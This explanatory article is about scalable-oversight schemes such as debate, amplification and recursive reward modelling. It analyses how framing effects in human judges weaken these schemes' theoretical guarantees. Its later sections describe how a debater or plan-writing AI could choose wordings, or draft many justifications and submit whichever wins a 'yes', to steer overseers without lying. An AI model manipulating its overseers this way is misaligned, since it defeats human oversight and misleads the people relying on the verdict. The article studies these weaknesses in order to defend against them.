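# Framing effects and inconsistent preferences in AI oversight that splits questions into parts

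## How oversight by decomposition works and what it needs from people

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to check unaided. Several of the best-known proposals use decomposition, which replaces a hard question with smaller questions that a person can judge and combines the answers by a stated rule. A framing effect is a change in a person's answer caused by how the question is asked (its wording, the answer format, the order or grouping of questions) and not by what it is about. Framing effects matter to these proposals because all their results depend on people's answers to the small questions.

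### Why people cannot check some AI outputs

Developers already depend on human judgment to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system in training learns to produce outputs that this model scores highly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human evaluators as fast becoming the weak link in this process. Outputs are growing longer and more complex, and evaluators work under time pressure, so training ends up rewarding behaviour that only looks good.

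How well a person can judge work depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first describes tasks that people can do themselves, which a system can learn by imitation. It then describes tasks that people cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, a person cannot judge an answer even with an explanation, because the flaw may be too subtle to notice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". Time might reveal whether a policy worked, but a training process that waits years for each judgment learns very slowly.

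Take an invented case. A company wants to test a new heart drug on 600 volunteers. An AI system reads the application, several thousand pages of it, and recommends approval. The official who has to sign cannot reread everything, and might well miss a flaw in the statistics anyway. So someone, or some system, splits "Should the regulator approve this drug trial?" into four leaf questions, a leaf being a subquestion that nobody splits any further:

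1. Do the earlier studies give good reason to expect that the drug works?
2. Is the risk of liver damage to the volunteers acceptable?
3. Is the trial large enough to reveal a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand?
4. Does the consent form tell volunteers what they need to know?

Combining the answers is simple here, because the application is approved only if all four are yes. The judge (the person who answers the leaf questions, or a model trained to predict what people would answer) doesn't need a view of the application as a whole. Christiano and colleagues break down a similar case, a choice between two designs for a public transit system, into usefulness, cost and risk, and then into smaller items such as waiting times and interest rates. They note that combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks to accept. In the drug trial, the second leaf question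 already requires a judgment of that sort.

### Four ways to divide the work

Iterated amplification gives a person a team of AI assistants, then trains a single assistant to match the whole team. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion, which a copy of the current model answers. After a fixed number of these rounds, the person writes a final answer. The model trains on these final answers until it can produce similar ones alone, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working unaided. The model learns the easiest answers first, which then lets it learn slightly harder ones. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person picks subquestions and combines answers, and they expect that AI might eventually write the subquestions too. Their experiments used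 five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written algorithm in the person's role, so they did not test how consistent real people's answers would be.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to evaluating finished work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with a reward model that learns from a user's feedback to score an agent's behaviour. When the behaviour becomes too complex for the user to evaluate unaided, agents from the previous round help. To evaluate a fantasy novel, one helper might summarise the plot and another assess the flow of the prose. For the drug trial, helpers would report on the liver data or the consent form. The user chooses the parts and combines the reports into one evaluation. Leike and colleagues stress that the split has to be exhaustive, because the new agent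 may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one agent could propose the split while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones at higher levels.

In debate, two AI systems give answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks one winner. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their clearest illustration is a dispute over how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, so the opponent picks that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number that the judge can test. The judge rules only on the one leaf that the debaters reach, and nobody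 combines the answers to the other parts. The reason to trust the ruling is that an opponent with a better point to contest would have contested it. If one debater defends approval of the drug trial and the other attacks the second leaf, the official's verdict on liver damage decides the whole case. There is some evidence that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that it raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent.

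Oversight by decomposition draws on a broader idea called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from the AI safety organisation Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. A program called a recipe describes how to break the task down, and people or language models then do the pieces. For the drug trial, the recipe would contain the four leaf questions and the rule that all four answers must be yes. Four strangers could each answer one question without seeing the other three. Ought first tried the approach with teams of people. The approach is attractive because a supervisor can inspect each step of the reasoning instead of only the final result.

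An important difference between the schemes is who writes the questions. In Irving and colleagues' description of amplification, a Questioner writes subquestions, an Answerer answers them and a Checker combines the results. The Questioner in standard amplification learns from subquestions that people wrote, whereas in debate a system trained to win does much of the Questioner's job. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater barred from lying may still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

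### Frames and consistency

A frame is any feature of how someone asks a question that doesn't change what the question is about. Suppose the earlier studies point to liver damage in 2 of every 100 volunteers. The official could see the second leaf as "2 in 100 volunteers will suffer liver damage. Is that acceptable?" or as "98 in 100 volunteers will have no liver damage. Is that acceptable?" Each description implies the other. Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions get the same answer.

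Procedure invariance requires that preferences also stay the same whichever method is used to ask about them. If the company offers a high-dose and a low-dose version of the trial, the regulator could ask the official to choose between them or to score each out of 100. An official who chooses the low dose but gives the high dose the better score violates procedure invariance, and a decomposition that collects scores will then favour a different trial from one that collects choices.

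Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the example also included a medium dose, the official might prefer low to medium because it is a little safer, and medium to high for the same reason, yet prefer high to low because the difference in benefit over the full range is too large to ignore. Such circular preferences are a particular problem for debate. Irving and colleagues explain the method with a choice of holiday, in which the first debater wins only by naming the best destination, because the opponent can answer any other with a better one. With circular preferences there is no best dose, so the second debater can win by answering any dose with one the official prefers.

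Anyone can check for these violations without knowing the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates this with an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomised whether the name at the top sounded White or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. Most people would agree that it should not have, even without knowing which applicants deserved a call.

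### Noise, error and unstable verdicts

A leaf answer can go wrong because of random noise, a systematic mistake about the facts, or a judge whose verdict changes with how the question is framed. These problems need quite different remedies, though they are easily lumped together as "human bias".

Noise is variation without a pattern. The official is tired or skips a line, and would have answered differently on another day. Suppose the correct answer to all four leaves is yes, and a judge says yes to each with probability 0.9, independently. The judge says yes to all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the rule rejects a sound trial about a third of the time. With three independent judges per leaf and a majority vote, each leaf is answered correctly with probability 0.972, and all four with probability 0.89. With nine judges per leaf, the probability that all four are correct rises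 above 0.99. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models the judge as a function from a question to a probability distribution over answers. On that model, a procedure can correct for noise by sampling enough answers.

Sampling more judges does not correct a systematic error. In the third leaf, for example, most people might feel that 600 volunteers must be plenty to reveal a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, but the chance of seeing even one case is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, about 45 per cent. More judges would only make the wrong majority firmer. The calculation above is also generous in assuming that judges err independently, since reviewers share biases, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) emphasises. But this question has a correct answer, and the AISI post's remedy is to ask different questions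 that avoid the mistake. A decomposition could ask the judge to check the multiplication instead of asking whether the sample feels large enough.

In the liver damage example, suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of officials accept the risk when they read that 98 in 100 volunteers will be unharmed, and 40 per cent accept it when they read that 2 in 100 will be harmed. Asking a thousand more officials per wording would make both percentages more precise, but the two majorities would still disagree. The medical evidence doesn't settle the matter either, since both groups have the same evidence. Some officials may simply have failed to notice that the two sentences are equivalent, a mistake that a side-by-side comparison would correct. Others may see the equivalence and still answer differently depending on the wording. Psychologists speak of constructed preferences, which people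 form while answering instead of retrieving them from memory. A constructed preference may have no frame-free version for a better protocol to uncover.

This inconsistency is a particular problem for oversight because the schemes often have no other standard for judging answers. Christiano and colleagues say they have no external measure of a good answer; the standard is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers. Formal analyses of debate go further and treat the human judgments as defining what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. If the official says yes to a risk under one wording and no to the same risk under another, both answers are correct by that definition, and the choice of wording decides the case before the protocol begins.

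### Early warnings

The designers of these schemes identified human bias as a risk from the start. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches one's existing beliefs. They proposed taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and identifying questions on which people judge badly. They also suggested an experiment that would take a subject on which unaided answers are prone to bias and measure whether a longer debate changes the bias.

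Because of this worry, Irving and Askell called for social scientists to join the field. They expected different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases, and thought debate might improve the verdicts of strong judges but worsen those of weak ones. Language models in 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short summary of the paper, gave two examples of unreliable answers. Judgments of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the word "morally" appears in the question, and people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex.

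Irving and Askell mostly treated such shifts as errors. They held that a right answer exists in the cases they discussed, and one definition they offered was the answer a person would give with their biases corrected, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. But they also wrote that they did not expect people to conform to any philosophically consistent notion of values, which is close to the problem of the liver-damage leaf. The concern has since become mainstream in the field. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, puts "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first in a list of five bottlenecks in human supervision. There is less experimental work. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science*, which draws on Irving and Askell, calls for tests with human subjects of how small perturbations affect oversight protocols, and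 lists this among the questions on which the institute knew of no prior work.

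## What the proofs assume about the judge's answers

Theorists have proved that debate and some related schemes can reward AI systems for correct answers while a person checks only a tiny part of the work. Each proof has conditions. Some limit how much computation the AI systems have to do, and others limit how much the final answer may depend on a few of the judge's answers. None requires the judge to give the same answer to two wordings of one question.

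### The judge as an oracle

In the first analysis of debate, Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a fast algorithm. If both sides play perfectly, such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues offered this result only as an analogy.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replaced the algorithm with an oracle, and later proofs also use one. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any query in one step. Here it is a function O that takes the text of a question, coded as a string of bits, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The task is a set of instructions M in ordinary language, some of which call for a human answer. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether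 caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires a query to O.

The proofs treat human judgment as a black box because nobody can write down the program that produces it. Some theorems show how a weak verifier can check a much more powerful prover, but they fail once the computation may consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by making two provers compete. In the simplest version, debater A writes out every step of the instructions, including a predicted human answer wherever one is needed. Debater B points to one step that A allegedly got wrong, and a person checks only that step. This takes at most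 one human answer, however long the transcript is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a computation of s elementary steps, it is enough for the judge to read log₂ s + 3 bits of the transcript, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

In this model, the correct answer to the task is whatever M produces when O supplies the human answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 results, describes the aim as giving the AI the same incentives that unlimited human judgment would give. So a successful protocol takes far less human labour than putting every question to a person, but it does not improve on the answers the person would have given.

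### How far a small shift can travel

Real judges disagree with one another, so the 2023 paper also considers a random oracle, which answers yes to each text z with probability O(z), independently each time it is consulted. The instructions decide a question if they output yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no.

Randomness brings a new problem, because small discrepancies can add up over a long computation. If each of T steps is off by about 1/T, the final probability may be off by a large amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz. Write a(x, O) for the probability that M outputs yes on input x when O supplies the answers. The condition is that for every input x and every alternative oracle O′,

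|a(x, O) − a(x, O′)| < K × (the largest value of |O(z) − O′(z)| over all texts z).

With K = 4, a shift of 0.1 in the judge's answer probabilities can move the output by up to 0.4, which is more than the gap of 1/3 between the two thresholds. A plan's probability of outputting yes could drop from 0.7, above the upper threshold, to little more than 0.3, below the lower one.

The drug trial with four leaves, all of which need a yes, satisfies the condition with K = 4. If judges say yes to each leaf with probability 0.92, the trial passes with probability 0.92⁴, or about 0.72. If all four probabilities fall by 0.1, it passes with probability 0.45, which is neither a yes nor a no. This drop is smaller than the maximum of 0.4, but it is still enough to leave the trial without an answer.

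In the protocol for a random oracle, debater A must state a probability for each human answer. In the caffeine example, A might say that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If B challenges this, raters look at the study, and A wins if the fraction who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The same rule applies to the liver-damage leaf, with its invented acceptance rates of 70 per cent for the wording about unharmed volunteers and 40 per cent for the other. A debater wins by stating 0.70 for the first wording and 0.40 for the second. A debater who tried to look past the wording and said 0.55 both times would lose both times. With K = 4, the constants in the proof allow an error of less than 1 in 2,400, and checking it takes more than 100 million sampled answers. Those constants are a poor guide to what the protocol would require in practice, but training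 under this rule would still teach debaters how wording affects people's answers.

The Lipschitz condition compares two oracles' answers to the same text, so it does not directly cover one oracle's answers to two different texts. It can still limit framing effects if O′(z) stands for the answer O would give to a reworded version of z. If rewording never moved an answer by more than 0.02, the result of a plan with K = 4 would move by less than 0.08, and most clear verdicts would not change. A shift of 0.3, as in the liver-damage example, gives a bound of 1.2, which rules out nothing because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

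### Flaws that nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, A must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, which would take far too long for many questions. Recursive debate tries to avoid this by expanding only the part in dispute at each round, as in the earlier example of counting primes.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose when people played both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which a few steps were false and neither side knew which ones. The simplest example is RSA-2048, an enormous number that fast tests show to be composite although nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater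 would have to make progress on factoring the number. Splitting the range further only hides the false claim among more true ones. The same problem appeared in arguments about physics problems. In two honest arguments mapped as trees, the largest disagreement at any leaf was roughly 100 against 96 per cent. The honest side often needed a judge who was at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

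Framing effects are a different problem from obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, the false leaf has a right answer, and the judge would give it if anyone could point to the leaf. In the liver-damage case, everybody knows which leaf is in dispute and the judge can easily answer it, but the answer changes with the wording. A debater powerful enough to locate the false step would solve the RSA case but would not help with the liver-damage case. Barnes and Christiano list ambiguous language, and sets of true claims with a misleading overall implication, as separate problems with separate remedies.

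### Stable decompositions

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) deals with obfuscation by letting the second debater admit uncertainty. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among q and neither side can tell which it is, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice cannot find a badly wrong estimate to attack, so she earns very little reward.

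The drawback is that Bob can also damage a correct argument by shading many probabilities down a little. An honest Alice can only be sure of winning if small errors in the subclaims have small effects on the whole, and ρ-stability makes this precise. Suppose the correct answers to a set of subquestions are altered at random, in any way that changes each answer with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable at that point if, for every ε, the combined result then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. This definition comes from the corrected version of July 2026, which uses the overall probability that each answer changes and allows the changes to be correlated in any way. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem.

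Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether most studies support a drug. Suppose two-thirds of them do. The majority survives unless about a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, turn out to be worthless. Flipping a random quarter of the favourable studies therefore overturns the result with the fewest changes. Each favourable study then changes with probability 1/4, and the majority disappears with probability 1. The second probability is four times the first, so the decomposition has ρ = 4.

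The four-leaf drug trial also has ρ = 4, because flipping one leaf at random changes each answer with probability 1/4 and always changes the outcome. When a rule needs a yes from every leaf, ρ grows with the number of leaves and reaches 99 with 99 leaves. With a two-thirds majority, ρ stays near 4 however many studies there are. A narrow majority is much worse. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 50 favourable papers out of 99, where a single bad one overturns the result, so a checker must examine all 50.

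These assumptions are harder to meet in deeper debates. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice with a stable decomposition of depth d has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, that is 1/16 at depth 1, 1/256 at depth 3, 1/4,096 at depth 5 and about one in four million at depth 10. The reward for honesty has to be distinguishable from the errors in Bob's estimates, so deep debates need either very accurate estimates or a very stable argument. The bound on errors caused by the leaf answers also grows with depth. If each leaf answer changes with probability ε, the answers one level up change with probability at most 4ε, and those three levels up with probability at most 64ε. If a framing effect flipped each leaf answer with probability 1/64, the bound three levels up would be 1, so it would rule nothing out.

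Li and colleagues show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity mathematicians already used to measure how many inputs a verifier has to look at. They use it to build a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim and states an answer to each part. Bob computes the sensitivity of the split, and Alice loses if it exceeds the permitted ρ. Otherwise, Bob samples a subclaim at random, with probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if Alice's overall claim is false. After d levels, his chance of having reached a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ^d, so he has to repeat the debate roughly ρ^d times. For a two-thirds majority of 99 papers repeated over five levels, he needs on the order of a thousand debates, whereas the full tree has 9.5 billion leaves.

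They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box. Doing better would require knowing something about how human judgment produces answers, and they doubt that the classical methods for opening up the box could be applied to it.

Both papers defend the stability requirement by pointing to human fallibility. An argument that depends on the exact combination of many fuzzy judgments deserves suspicion, so a protocol loses little by rejecting it. In prover-estimator debate, only the honest prover needs stability. If the only available decomposition is unstable, a true claim may lose, but a dishonest prover gains nothing. This is a sensible way to fail when the worry is accepting a false claim, but the stability requirement does not protect against a stable argument whose leaves are all worded favourably.

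### When a few changed answers do not matter

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful, so they ask when a judge can safely deal with a single untrusted prover. One condition they propose is ε-robustness. A computation that makes ℓ calls to the oracle is ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same whenever at most εℓ of the oracle's answers change. When later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer may also alter the questions that follow, but only the answers changed directly count toward the εℓ limit.

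Robustness makes spot checks worthwhile. If a computation uses 10,000 human answers and is robust with ε = 0.01, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 100 of them to change the result. Someone who checks 300 answers at random will catch at least one false answer more than 95 per cent of the time. If one false answer were enough to change the result, 300 checks would catch it only 3 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent would take 9,500 checks. This is why nobody can check an unstable computation with only a few checks. Chen and colleagues credit Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with the general result that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) keeps the robust setting and makes the protocols more efficient.

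The two conditions are closely related. A two-thirds majority of studies is robust for any ε below 1/6, so if Alice lies about enough studies to change the answer, checking one study at random has at least a one-in-six chance of catching a lie. Bob's chance is at least one in four, because he samples only the studies that Alice calls favourable.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They suggest that designers could build it in through redundancy, for example by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This comes closer to addressing framing effects than anything in the formal definitions. The spot checks cannot detect framing effects because they compare the prover's reported answer with the answer people give to the same text, and the two will match if the prover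 reported it honestly.

### Two wordings and two correct answers

Mathematically, an oracle can accept the liver risk under the wording about unharmed volunteers and reject it under the other wording, because the two questions are different strings and a function can give them different values. The Lipschitz condition, ρ-stability and ε-robustness are all conditions on the computation that uses the answers, so this oracle violates none of them.

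If the user fixed the plan in advance with the first wording, the theorem guarantees that the debater defending approval can win, provided the judge answers yes to the other three leaves. With the second wording, it guarantees that the debater defending rejection can win. In either case, the winner doesn't have to lie, and the opponent has no wrong step to point to. Both guarantees are sound because the judge's answers are the only standard of correctness, but the wording determines whether they favor approval or rejection.

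The problem is worse when the AI writes the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper also covers a researcher who asks only whether caffeine helps and leaves the AI to produce a plan, justify it and carry it out. The plan and its justification form what complexity theorists call a witness, a piece of text that makes a claim checkable. The correct answer is yes if the instructions accept at least one witness, so one successful wording is enough. An AI could draft a hundred versions of the justification, predict how people would respond to each and submit the one that gets a yes. By the theorem's definition, it would have found a valid witness and answered correctly.

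The proofs for the recursive protocols assume a little more. The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers questions for which a checkable proof of yes exists exactly when the answer is yes, and a checkable proof of no exactly when the answer is no. If one wording gives an acceptable proof of yes and another an acceptable proof of no, the theorem does not apply to the question. Li and colleagues similarly require that, for every decomposition accepted by the rule that combines the answers, correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole. If the rule accepted both versions of the liver-damage leaf, Alice could use whichever suited her and answer every part truthfully, and Bob would have no false subclaim to find.

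These theorems hold despite framing effects only because they exclude questions where different wordings can prove opposite answers. Someone has to check that a given question is not one of these. Li and colleagues ask that people be able to verify the combining rule easily, so the check again depends on human judgment. The designer could also rule out one of the two wordings so that the theorem covers the question again, but the choice of which one to rule out would determine the answer.

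*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* avoids the circularity by using a model in which each statement has a truth value that doesn't depend on the judge. The model bounds how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and a framing effect can count as such an error. But it leaves out statements without a definite truth value, and an answer to "Is this risk acceptable?" may well be one of those. The model can handle the leaf about whether 600 volunteers are enough to reveal a rare side effect, but it is much less clear that it can handle the leaf about liver damage.

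### One frame across many leaves

Stability does not reliably protect an argument against framing. A robust argument should survive a few distorted answers, which would be enough if frames affected a few leaves at random. But a plan usually contains one template question that judges answer many times with the same wording, so a frame in that wording can distort many answers at once.

Suppose judges accept 400 of 600 studies as evidence that a drug works, a two-thirds majority. If each of the 400 favourable verdicts flips independently with probability 0.1, about 40 will flip, give or take 6. Losing the majority would take 100 flips, which will essentially never happen. But if the template changes from "Would you accept this study as evidence?" to "Would you reject this study as evidence?", and judges are harsher on 120 borderline studies under the second version, all 120 favourable verdicts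 flip together. Support then falls to 280 out of 600, less than half.

The definition of ρ-stability allows for answers that change together, which is one of its strengths, but it requires each answer to have a small probability of changing. When the template changes, each of the 120 borderline verdicts changes with certainty. With ε = 1 and ρ = 4, the bound on the chance of a different result is 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Robustness does not help either, because 120 of the 600 answers is a fifth, and this majority is robust only to changes in less than a sixth.

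Averaging over many leaves therefore gives less protection than one would expect from their number. Li and colleagues note that, in an extreme case where all the leaves of a tree put the same text to the oracle, the whole tree amounts to a single question. Leaves that share a template have different texts and count as separate questions in the proofs, but they behave somewhat like one question with respect to the template's effect.

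The 2023 paper recognises that human judgment is fallible and leaves open whether its results extend to an oracle that gives wrong answers. It suggests two versions of the problem, one with arbitrary errors on a limited number of queries and one with errors on a randomly selected set. A shared frame fits neither version very well, because it can affect every leaf and causes most of its errors where judges were already close to undecided.

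### Who writes the questions

How much this matters depends on who controls the wording, and here the protocols differ a good deal.

| Protocol | Who writes the subquestions | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate with a given plan | The user, in advance; the first debater supplies the details of each step | Point to one step as wrong |
| Doubly-efficient debate with the plan as a witness | The first debater, who writes the plan and its justification | Point to one step as wrong |
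| Prover-estimator debate | The prover, at every level | Give probabilities for the subclaims, after which the prover chooses where to go next |
| The protocol of Li and colleagues | The first debater, at every level, under a combining rule that all parties agree in advance | Object that the split is too sensitive, or sample a subclaim |
| The single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues | Nobody during the exchange; a computation fixed in advance generates them | There is no opponent; the verifier checks a sample |

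*Debate is efficient with your time* belongs with the fixed computations, since all parties know in advance the function that they want to evaluate.

A fixed plan is safer because its author has no stake in the particular case, but a careless author can still choose a loaded template, and the AI keeps some influence. In the caffeine example, the researcher writes the question about methodological flaws, but debater A selects the passages from each study that explain why it belongs in the analysis. In prover-estimator debate and in Li and colleagues' protocol, an AI that is trying to win writes every subquestion. Those subquestions may be very different from the questions researchers have used to measure how consistent people are.

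The opponent's permitted moves do little to counter this power. Bob can object that a step is false, a probability is wrong or a split is too sensitive, but he cannot object that a question is fair in content but loaded in wording. The rules Barnes and Christiano used with human debaters came closer to allowing this objection. Each round included an extra question about which answer was better in light of everything said in that round, and an honest debater could use it to argue that a set of true claims gave a misleading impression. The judge's answer to that question would also depend on its wording.

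## How wording and answer format change a judgment

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how much people's answers change when only the wording changes. Most of them concern gambles, medical statistics and consumer goods, not AI outputs. In the best-known cases, a new wording turns a majority for an option into a majority against it. But the size of the shift varies widely with the task, and part of it has a reasonable explanation.

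### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one that had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, but with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The sure option was chosen by 72 per cent of students who read about lives saved and 22 per cent of those who read about deaths.

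Each student saw only one version, so nobody visibly changed their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 in every 100 students would have answered differently under the other wording, because fewer switches could not take 72 down to 22. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise does not seem to protect much against it.

The original effect was unusually large. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the problem with about 6,300 people in 36 samples from several countries. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, translates a d of 0.60 into a rise from 36 to 64 per cent in the share of people who choose an option. The effect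 in the 2014 study was statistically significant in 86 per cent of the samples and hardly differed between American and foreign samples, or between laboratory and online ones.

Other large datasets give similar figures. Kühberger cites an analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, in which 63 per cent chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41 per cent when it was described as a loss. A broader analysis that corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish only positive results) found d = 0.52, with values from 0.16 to 0.91 across variants of the task. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* found a slightly larger effect, d = 0.69, when people were facing a real epidemic.

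The 22-point gap between 63 and 41 per cent is less than half the original, but a majority vote would still go opposite ways under the two wordings. Familiarity with the problem does not obviously reduce the effect either. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had seen the disease problem before, and the effect was no smaller for people who had.

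### One figure, two descriptions

The liver-damage leaf is closer to attribute framing, in which people evaluate a single thing by a single figure, because the official does not have to choose between a sure thing and a gamble. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new treatment for a rare disease. Some people read that 85 per cent of patients survive at least five years, and others that 15 per cent die within five years. People typically rate a treatment more highly when they read the survival figure.

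Researchers have studied the size of this effect less thoroughly. In *A meta-analytic review of framing effect*, Piñon and Gambara combined 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and found d = 0.26 for attribute framing, against 0.44 for risky choices like the disease problem. A later analysis of food labels, which Kühberger describes, found a large effect on people's attitudes to the food (0.82) and almost none on what they intended to do (0.05). The effect on attitudes matters more for oversight, because the protocol collects evaluations and uses them whether or not the evaluator acts on them.

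Framing also affects moral judgments, which overseers sometimes have to make. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles with almost 50,000 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.50 in experiments where different people saw different wordings. Correcting for publication bias reduced this to 0.22, roughly the difference between 45 and 55 per cent of people giving a particular answer. The average effect may therefore be too small to overturn a clear majority, but it could overturn a narrow one.

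Framing can affect particular questions much more than the average. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* describes an experiment in which people chose between two drugs after reading a replication rate, the share of repeat studies that confirm a finding. At a rate of 92 per cent, 93 per cent of people favoured the drug Trocamazor under the positive framing and 42 per cent under the negative one. The gap remained when the rate was given as a plain count. At 4 in 10, the shares were 82 and 36 per cent. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are too wide to be chance. The choice also depended on the same kind of judgment as the first leaf of the drug trial, which is whether earlier studies give good reason to expect that a drug works.

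Another common technique, goal framing, stresses either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. Piñon and Gambara found an effect of 0.44 here as well, but the later meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews found very small, mostly insignificant effects. A change of emphasis may therefore have little or no influence on people.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The answer format can reverse a preference even when the description stays the same. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. For example, a 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 15 per cent chance of $60 are each worth $9 on average. People often chose the bet they were more likely to win, but many of the same people put a higher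 price on the bet with the larger prize when they priced each one separately. This pattern, called preference reversal, violates procedure invariance.

Economists had good reason to doubt the effect, because much of their theory assumes that a person who prefers one thing to another will also value it more highly. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect was a product of the psychologists' methods and had no bearing on economics, but reversals remained common in their experiments too. They paid people according to their answers, in case earlier participants had been careless because little was at stake. They let people declare indifference between the bets, in case a forced choice had hidden it. They also asked for prices without mentioning selling, in case people had treated pricing as haggling and named a high figure out of habit.

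The failure of these explanations matters for oversight because each suggests a simple remedy. If carelessness caused the reversals, developers could pay judges more for careful answers, and if indifference did, a "no preference" button would be enough. Neither remedy removed the reversals in the laboratory, though either might still be worth having.

### Preferences formed while answering

Results like these led Slovic and others to argue that people construct many of their preferences. In the experiments, people chose the likely win and put a higher price on the long shot much more often than they did the reverse. If each person had a stored value for each bet, and choosing and pricing were two imperfect ways of reading it, these contradictions should have gone in both directions about equally often. The imbalance makes more sense if the method of asking helps to produce the preference.

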